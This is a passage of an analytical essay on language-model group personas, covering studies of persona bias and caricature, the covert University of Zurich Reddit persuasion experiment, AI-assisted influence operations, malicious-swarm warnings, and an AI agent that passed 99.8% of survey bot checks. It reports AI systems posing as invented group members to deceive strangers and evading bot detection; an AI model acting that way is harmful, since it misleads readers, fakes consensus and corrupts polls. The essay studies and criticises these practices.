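Early research found cruder faults. *Role-Play Paradox in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) recounts studies from 2023 showing that some personas made ChatGPT more toxic and others made models worse at reasoning. *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas on four models and found that the amount of harmful output depended on the persona in all four, with ChatGPT varying the most. When asked to speak like a gay person and given a generalisation about the Japanese, ChatGPT replied, "Oh honey, you can say that again!"

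These faults appear to be smaller in newer models. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 choose a role for a model to play before it was asked a harmful question. GPT-3.5's refusal rate dropped from 92.5% to 74.5%, but GPT-4o's dropped only from 97% to 95%. Most of those roles were occupations, so the comparison with demographic personas is indirect. The gap in factual accuracy between the best and worst personas also narrowed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

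They haven't disappeared, though, as Grok's MechaHitler episode and the drop in strict instruction-following that Ji and colleagues measured both show. Recent studies of group personas mostly measure stereotypes and opinions, so they can't show how much of the earlier toxicity remains.

### National personas

Naming a country helps a model get national averages roughly right. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by C. Wang in which adding the country to European personas raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but barely improved the model's predictions about individual citizens.

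Chen and colleagues used the World Values Survey to test how accurately four models could answer as individuals from 63 countries. The best model was right 25% of the time. A simple table of the most common answer among people of the same country, age, sex, education and type of settlement was right 39% of the time. On American attitudes, the best models were about as accurate as such a table. Some of the difference comes from the international survey's longer answer scales, but the table was scored on those scales too.

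Companies and researchers have begun to publish ready-made national populations of personas. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collections, for instance, use official statistics to match the make-up of countries such as Japan and India. Those statistics don't determine what opinions a model gives the personas. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even when the proportions of each sex, age group and region are exactly right, the results stay biased if the answers within those groups are wrong. For example, a simulated Japan could have the right number of rural women over 70 and still misrepresent their views.

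Kwok and colleagues found in 2024 that stating a persona's country made its answers more realistic, but prompting it in that country's language made them less realistic, according to a passage quoted by the website SCTY (2025). If that still holds, a language learner who chats in Turkish with a simulated Turkish grandmother would get less realistic answers than if they chatted in English.

It is also unclear whose version of a country a persona should present. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, so a Nigerian persona probably reflects Nigerians who post online, and foreigners who write about Nigeria, more than it reflects other Nigerians.

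Censorship makes models' portrayals of national groups less accurate. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple models of word meaning on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which China censors, and Chinese Wikipedia, which it blocks. The model trained on Baidu Baike put "democracy" closer to "chaos", while the one trained on Wikipedia put it closer to "stability". A model speaking as a Chinese person could plausibly reproduce either association, depending on which kind of text dominated its training.

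Surveys can't easily settle how accurately a model portrays people who fear the state, because those people may not answer pollsters honestly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but that support was between 50% and 70% when the survey method concealed individual answers. A simulated population with 90% support would match what Chinese citizens tell pollsters, while one with 60% might be closer to what they believe. A model can report both figures when it describes China, but it has to give one answer when it speaks as a Chinese citizen.

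### Ideological personas

Political personas tend to be more partisan than the people they represent. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from a survey of American voters in 2020 and let up to 500 of them post and follow each other on a simulated Twitter. With full personas, Democrats and Republicans separated almost completely. The researchers then removed whom each person loved or hated, which party they supported and how they had voted, but kept their ideology and main concerns. Connections across party lines rose towards the level in real Twitter networks.

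Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records people's views on everything it asks about, including topics they rarely think about. Once those answers are in a prompt, each can influence every post. Adding hobbies and other non-political details didn't make the personas less partisan.

A very short prompt can have the opposite effect. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models given only a political leaning mostly wrote neutral posts. Adding examples of a real user's posts made the partisan personas more faithful but the neutral ones less neutral.

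It is harder to say whether models caricature left and right equally, but some distortions affect both. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), three larger models overestimated how many of Democratic voters' contacts were Democrats and how many of Republican voters' contacts were Republicans.

Other errors favour one political side. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election in which every state the simulation got wrong was one that Donald Trump had won. Simulated liberal Republicans also switched to Kamala Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump, but that difference alone proves little because real liberal Republicans may also switch more often. In South Korea, by contrast, the simulation in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded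 Agent Simulation* (2026) overestimated support for the conservative party by three to five percentage points in both the 2020 and 2024 general elections.

A persona may also drift back towards the model's default views. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on political questionnaires by default but moved well to the right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites work in which models debating each other converged on left-leaning positions even when they had opposing identities. A student who asks a model to play a committed conservative might therefore get one who concedes too early. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because in *Persona Perspectives* (2026) liberal and conservative personas changed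 the associations between words in very similar ways across eight models.

Models therefore caricature both sides, and the direction of any extra bias depends on the country and the task. A fairer test would compare personas of committed conservatives and socialists with real people of equally strong views. *CoMPosT* (2023) introduced a way to measure how far a persona exaggerates its group's traits and applied it to Republicans and Democrats. Most research since then has used the same two parties, even though Democrats are a poor stand-in for socialists.

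### Which prompts help

| Change | Measured effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Give the identity as answers in an interview, not as "You are a Hispanic woman" | Distance from real opinions fell from 0.14 to 0.12 in the best model; fewer marked words in all five | Lutz and colleagues |
| Use a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", not a label | Fewer marked words in all five models; no clear gain on opinions in the best model | Lutz and colleagues |
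| Add age, sex, job, nationality and relationship status to race | Closed about a third of the gap in variety between personas and people | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
| Vary the wording of questions and the order of options | Cut the error in the spread of answers by 21% | Jang and colleagues |
| Ask for the whole population's spread of answers, with no persona | Error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for personas | Jang and colleagues |

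Interview prompts and names are easy to use, and they sometimes remove a fault completely. When Lutz and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English. When they put the same label in interview form, all were in English. Names probably help because they often accompany what people write about themselves. Wang and colleagues found that names such as Darnell Pierre usually brought Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote, though names helped less with white personas. But names can also mislead a model, which portrayed someone with the surname Jeanbaptiste, common among Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

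Detailed biographies help less than one might expect. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies in which "digital twins" built from rich information about real individuals gave answers that correlated only about 0.2 with those individuals' own. They warn that more detail may simply make a persona more predictable. Basic demographic facts help even less, because they reveal little about real people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that such facts explained under 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

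Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, doesn't make its answers as varied as people's either. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until it wrote gibberish, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

The most effective change by far is to stop using a persona. Chen and colleagues also found that asking for the probability of each answer brought group results much closer to real ones than asking a persona for a single answer. Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction did at least as well as role-play. These findings give researchers good reason to have models describe a group instead of speaking as it, though description doesn't help a novelist who needs a character to talk.

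Changing the model itself may eventually work better than changing the prompt. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) presents one such method. On two World Values Survey questions, it came closer to the real spread of answers than several alternatives did, though two questions are not much evidence.

### Where the remaining error matters

Most of these errors matter little to a novelist. She needs one believable shopkeeper, not a representative sample, and she can reject a draft in which he brings up his heritage for no reason. The language learner is less able to spot a stereotype, but she could ask for a specific character, such as a grandmother who is an atheist and hates cooking. A student practicing debate often wants a typical opponent, as long as the persona doesn't give in or become a fanatic.

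The health chatbot carries more risk. If a model portrays Nigerians too uniformly, a chatbot with a Nigerian persona may assume a patient shares that persona's faith, diet or attitude to doctors. The company can reduce the risk by having the chatbot ask patients about these things.

For survey research, Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents good enough for testing a questionnaire, exploring which way opinion leans and comparing broad groups. They advise against using them to stand in for individuals or to study differences within a group. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and still recommends using simulated samples "only with great caution". In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

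Simulated audiences can also mislead people who test political messages on them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether AI edits made news articles more acceptable to Republicans, using 176 real Republicans and 176 simulated ones with matching profiles. The simulation overestimated how well the edits worked.

The error matters most when a simulation replaces people who have a right to be heard. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had Claude emulate individual voters' choices in three US elections. Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points and overestimated women's by 3.3 to 8.6. These errors largely cancelled out, so the overall result was never off by more than 3.1 points.

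## Where roleplay ends and astroturfing begins

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments, many under invented identities, on a Reddit forum where members try to change each other's minds.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million subscribers, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to a reply that changes their view. The researchers set up 34 accounts, had language models write the replies, and reviewed each one before posting it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) reports that Reddit's spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the accounts, leaving 13. Shadowbanning normally means hiding an account's posts from other people without telling its owner. By the researchers'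 count, the project's 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13.

Many of the commenters had invented lives. One wrote "as a Black man" that media companies not owned by Black people had spread the Black Lives Matter movement. Another claimed to have survived statutory rape at 15, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also describes commenters posing as a former surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy, and as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

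*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous write-up, describes three versions of the system. The researchers chose one at random for each post. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The community-style version used a model trained further on comments that had won deltas. The generic version won a delta 17% of the time, the personalised one 18% and the community-style one 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

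The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly, while the system drafted 16 replies to each post and had a model pick the best. The rates also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team answered, because the team left out posts that later disappeared. Even so, the generic version did better than about 96% of members who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

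### The defence and the response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the researchers' apology for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), they also said "an unaware setting was necessary" because they wanted to know how people would respond to a bad actor who didn't identify himself.

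That argument justifies only part of the deception. A test of covert persuasion has to hide that an AI is writing. The AI would need to pose as a rape survivor only if the researchers wanted to know whether that persona persuades people, and this experiment wasn't designed to find that out.

The researchers also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. This claim is hard to accept because The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

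The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation and described their forum as "a decidedly human space". They asked for an apology, asked that the results not be published, and filed a complaint with the university. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. In response to the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, once the affair became public, the committee promised stricter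 reviews and consultation with online communities, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands against the university and the team.

### Why the effect of the false identities is unknown

The researchers randomly varied the information the models were given about the person they were answering, but not the identities the models adopted. The generic and personalised versions had almost equal results, which suggests that targeting added little. This comparison does not measure the effect of posing as a Black man.

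*How Far Did They Go?* analyses an archive of comments that Reddit later let the moderators release. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, so it evidently includes some accounts that Reddit had shadowbanned. Llama 3.3 70B classified 42.9% of the comments as containing a first-person identity claim. About 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, which human members of the forum do much less often. Those citations could account for much of the models' success.

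Comparing deltas for comments with and without an identity claim wouldn't show whether the claims were persuasive either, because the models chose when to make one. They claimed to be survivors in discussions of sexual violence and surrogate mothers in discussions of surrogacy, and people may be more or less willing to change their minds on those subjects whoever is speaking. Comments were also picked as the best of 16 drafts, so a draft with an invented biography may have been chosen because its argument was also better.

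The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the personalised version. Readers can't confirm this from the archive, because it doesn't record which version or model wrote each comment. If the community-style model made the most identity claims, its poor results would be evidence that the claims weren't useful, but nobody outside the team can check whether it did.

### Influence operations

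Covert political and commercial campaigners have also used AI to pose as members of particular groups. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for clients with different aims. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

OpenAI publishes the most regular reports. In June 2025 it said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described a clearer case of group personas. The operators of a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China asked ChatGPT in Chinese for posts "posing as Americans from a variety of backgrounds". The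 posts complained that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced this material to a Chinese technology company with regional government contracts. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said the operators had joined a genuine American debate. Many Americans object to data centres, so the posts' arguments may have been reasonable, but the operators deceived readers about how many Americans were making them. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that neither this campaign nor a related one about tariffs seems to have been effective.

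Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went further, partly because they got other people to publish their material. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles. A Russian group ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The six-step scale measures how far an operation has spread.

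That rating is the best evidence so far that an operation of this kind can reach a large audience, but it is poor evidence about AI-written personas. OpenAI mostly saw the Russians use ChatGPT for reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work came from real Latin American employees who did not know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

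### The warning about swarms

These operations relied on people to manage the accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about systems that would need much less supervision. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their style, and adapt to people's reactions across several platforms.

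The central concern is "synthetic consensus", a false appearance of widespread agreement. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, but agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a reform will hurt pensioners, and that each independent complaint from a pensioner should multiply the odds by 1.5. One complaint raises her estimate to about 27%, and ten raise it to about 94%. But her estimate should be only 27% if one pensioner wrote all ten, and should stay at 20% if a campaign invented them.

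Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and they note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on news outlets they trust. They also cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could reduce the cost of such a campaign without helping it reach more people.

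*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a different group with the same lead author. It finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are yet running influence operations at scale. The group expects teams of people who use AI to come first, which fits the operations OpenAI has described.

The strongest evidence for large effects comes from open conversations. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers in experiments with 6,923 people. They were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and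 length. A model has less room to use this advantage in a single forum comment.

A covert chatbot also needs a chance to raise its subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage economic topics. This helps explain why the chatbot moved opinion so little.

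Accounts on a forum can avoid some of this difficulty by joining discussions that other people have started. The Zurich accounts faced the least difficulty because everyone they answered had asked to hear counterarguments. Their success is therefore a poor guide to how they would do on a football forum.

Simulations can't establish how coordinated AI agents affect real people's opinions. A simulation by He and colleagues added 80 such agents to discussions among 200 simulated people. Opposition rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 12.5 on abortion and only 0.5 on feminism. In a separate test on abortion, 20 agents or fewer had no detectable effect. The simulated people were also language models, and the agents made up more than a quarter of the participants.

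The evidence so far suggests that AI can change many people's minds once a conversation starts, but that covert operators struggle to start enough conversations. They could quickly overcome this if their agents learn to build a following, and even a small effect can decide a close vote.

### Two cases without a swarm

Around the start of November 2025, a US government shutdown interrupted food benefits for low-income families. AI-generated videos of Black women boasting about abusing those benefits spread on social media. In one, a woman said she sold $2,000 worth of food stamps a month for cash. Some videos carried visible watermarks identifying them as AI-generated, but many viewers still believed they were real. Fox News ran an article that treated such videos as real and later corrected it.

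Separate creators chasing views could each make one of these videos without coordinating, and a single popular clip could reach more people than a hundred fake commenters. The women didn't belong to the same group as most of the audience, but they were convincing because they seemed to confess to something that made their own group look bad. A video of an invented landlord laughing about evicting families would exploit the same effect for the opposite political side.

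In the second case, nobody reads what the persona writes. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published tests of an AI agent that filled in online surveys as a person with a given age, sex, race and politics. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch bots. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

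An AI agent that ticks "Black" on a survey is claiming to be Black, just as it would be if it wrote that in a sentence. No one may ever read its individual answers, but journalists will report the totals as what Black voters think. The poll would be wrong even if the person running the agent didn't care about politics and only wanted the fee that survey companies pay for each completed form.

### Five tests

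These cases suggest five questions to ask about a request for a group persona.

- Who will read the text? A language learner reads her own chat, while the Zurich comments went to people who wanted to hear from other members.
- Will those readers believe the membership claim? Context normally settles this for a novel. A label may not settle it for a video, as the watermarked clips showed.
- Does the claim serve as evidence? The false surrogate mother's experience was a reason to oppose the ban, and a ticked box is data in a poll.
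- Does one source pose as many? The accounts posing as Americans of various backgrounds made one operation look like a broad public.
- Who gains, and would readers judge the text differently if they knew? The Russian centre's employees were real and sincere, but their readers didn't know whom the work served.

A model has enough reason to refuse when strangers are likely to believe a false claim to belong to a group and treat it as evidence, even if there is only one speaker and nobody is paying. By this standard the Zurich comments were wrong, although the team was not promoting a cause and argued against whatever each poster believed.

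Posing as many independent speakers can be wrong even when all of them belong to the group they claim to belong to. If a landlords' association pays twenty real landlords to post its complaints as their own, or a tenants' union does the same with real tenants, that is ordinary astroturfing, with or without AI. Readers correctly believe that the speakers are landlords or tenants, but wrongly assume that each one decided independently to post.

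A hidden beneficiary matters when the secrecy helps make the text convincing. Gain alone is a poor test for astroturfing, because novelists earn money from their characters and parties hope to win votes with honest leaflets.

### The five requests

| Request | Readers, and whether they will believe the claim | Does it serve as evidence? | One source as many? | Who gains | What the model should do |
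|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish grandmother | The learner, who knows it is invented | No | No | The learner | Play her |
| Conservative and socialist debaters | The student, who knows it is invented | Only within the exercise | No | The student | Play both, with equal conviction |
| "Nigerian" health chatbot | Patients, some of whom may believe it | Yes, if it vouches for tablets | No | The company | Keep the voice, drop the claims |
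| Forum post, "As a Black man" | Strangers, who probably will | Usually | One request can't show this | The user, and perhaps a hidden sponsor | Help with the user's own account and invent nothing |
| 500 simulated voters | The researcher, then readers of the results | As a simulation | Only if someone presents them as real people | The researcher | Simulate them, but never answer a real poll |

The verdicts on the grandmother and the debaters would change if the user shared the text outside the conversation under a false description. The learner can't fairly publish her chat as an interview with a woman in Izmir, and the student can't fairly post the socialist's or the conservative's speech as a real voter's life story.

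The health chatbot's model receives the developer's instruction to be Nigerian but usually can't see the patients' screens, so it should act as if they haven't read a clear notice. It can greet patients in Nigerian Pidgin and use medicine names familiar in Lagos, which is probably most of what an honest developer wants. It shouldn't claim to have grown up there or taken the tablets.

An AI can often tell whether the researcher's request involves a simulation or a fraud. A spreadsheet of 500 imagined voters is plainly a simulation. But if an agent opens a polling company's website and finds a form asking for its age and race, it can tell that someone expects a person to answer. It should stop, whatever the user says the answers are for.

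### A closer look at the forum post

Suppose a user asks for a post that begins "As a Black man" and argues that body cameras haven't changed how the police treat people like him. The user may or may not be Black, and the model shouldn't guess. The Zurich team had a model guess ethnicity from people's posts, but its accuracy for any one person is unknown. Dialect and names are unreliable signs, and a man who writes formal English shouldn't have to sound Black to get help. Demanding proof would be worse, since few white users have to prove they are white before a model will edit their writing.

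The model can avoid most of the problem by letting the user describe his own experience. It can write the opening, leave a marked gap for something he has seen or experienced, and then make the general case. There it could cite a large trial in Washington, D.C., which found in 2017 that body cameras had no detectable effect on officers' use of force. If he asks it to invent an incident, it should decline without deciding whether he is Black, because an invented traffic stop would be false evidence either way.

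The four opening words may still be false. For a single post, the model should trust the user, since refusing would burden honest users and barely hinder an impostor. The case for refusing is stronger if the user reveals that the claim is false, for example by saying that he is white but the argument will sound better from a Black man.

The case also changes if he next asks for the same argument from a Latina nurse and then from a white veteran, since he can't be all three. He could be a novelist writing a scene set on a forum, so the model can ask where the posts will appear, though he may lie. The Zurich team's profiling prompt falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent", and the model had no way to check. An assurance like that should carry little weight when the request involves several invented people talking to strangers.

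The same approach applies to posts written in a national or ideological persona, but the emphasis differs. Foreign influence operations have a particular reason to fake "As a Polish citizen" before a Polish election, so a request to write as several unrelated Poles is a stronger warning sign at that time. The model can more easily leave out claims like "I have voted Republican for forty years" or "I have been a socialist since I was sixteen," and an honest user can add his own history in a sentence. A Black man describing how the police treat him would lose much more if the model left out his identity.

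The model can also warn the user about the forum's rules. On r/changemyview, a Black man who truthfully gives his race could still break the rule against AI-generated comments if he posts a model's draft without disclosing that AI wrote it. Other forums may welcome the same help. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI tools used openly and without impersonation could bring more people into public debate, including those who lack time or fluency in the language.

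Other signs of astroturfing can't be seen within a single conversation. An AI company can compare accounts, and OpenAI found clusters working on the same campaign this way. But it sees only what people do with its own models, and in the Russian case they used them mostly for office paperwork. The platform where posts appear can see each account's creation date and past posts, and which accounts act together. According to the Zurich team, members of r/changemyview never raised the suspicion that an AI was writing its comments. Reddit, however, told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

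Platforms also make mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots, and a Black man whose post reads too smoothly would be an easy target. They recommend looking for suspicious coordination rather than judging the content of posts. That would help Reddit catch one operator running thirteen accounts without having to decide whether a man who posts once is really Black.
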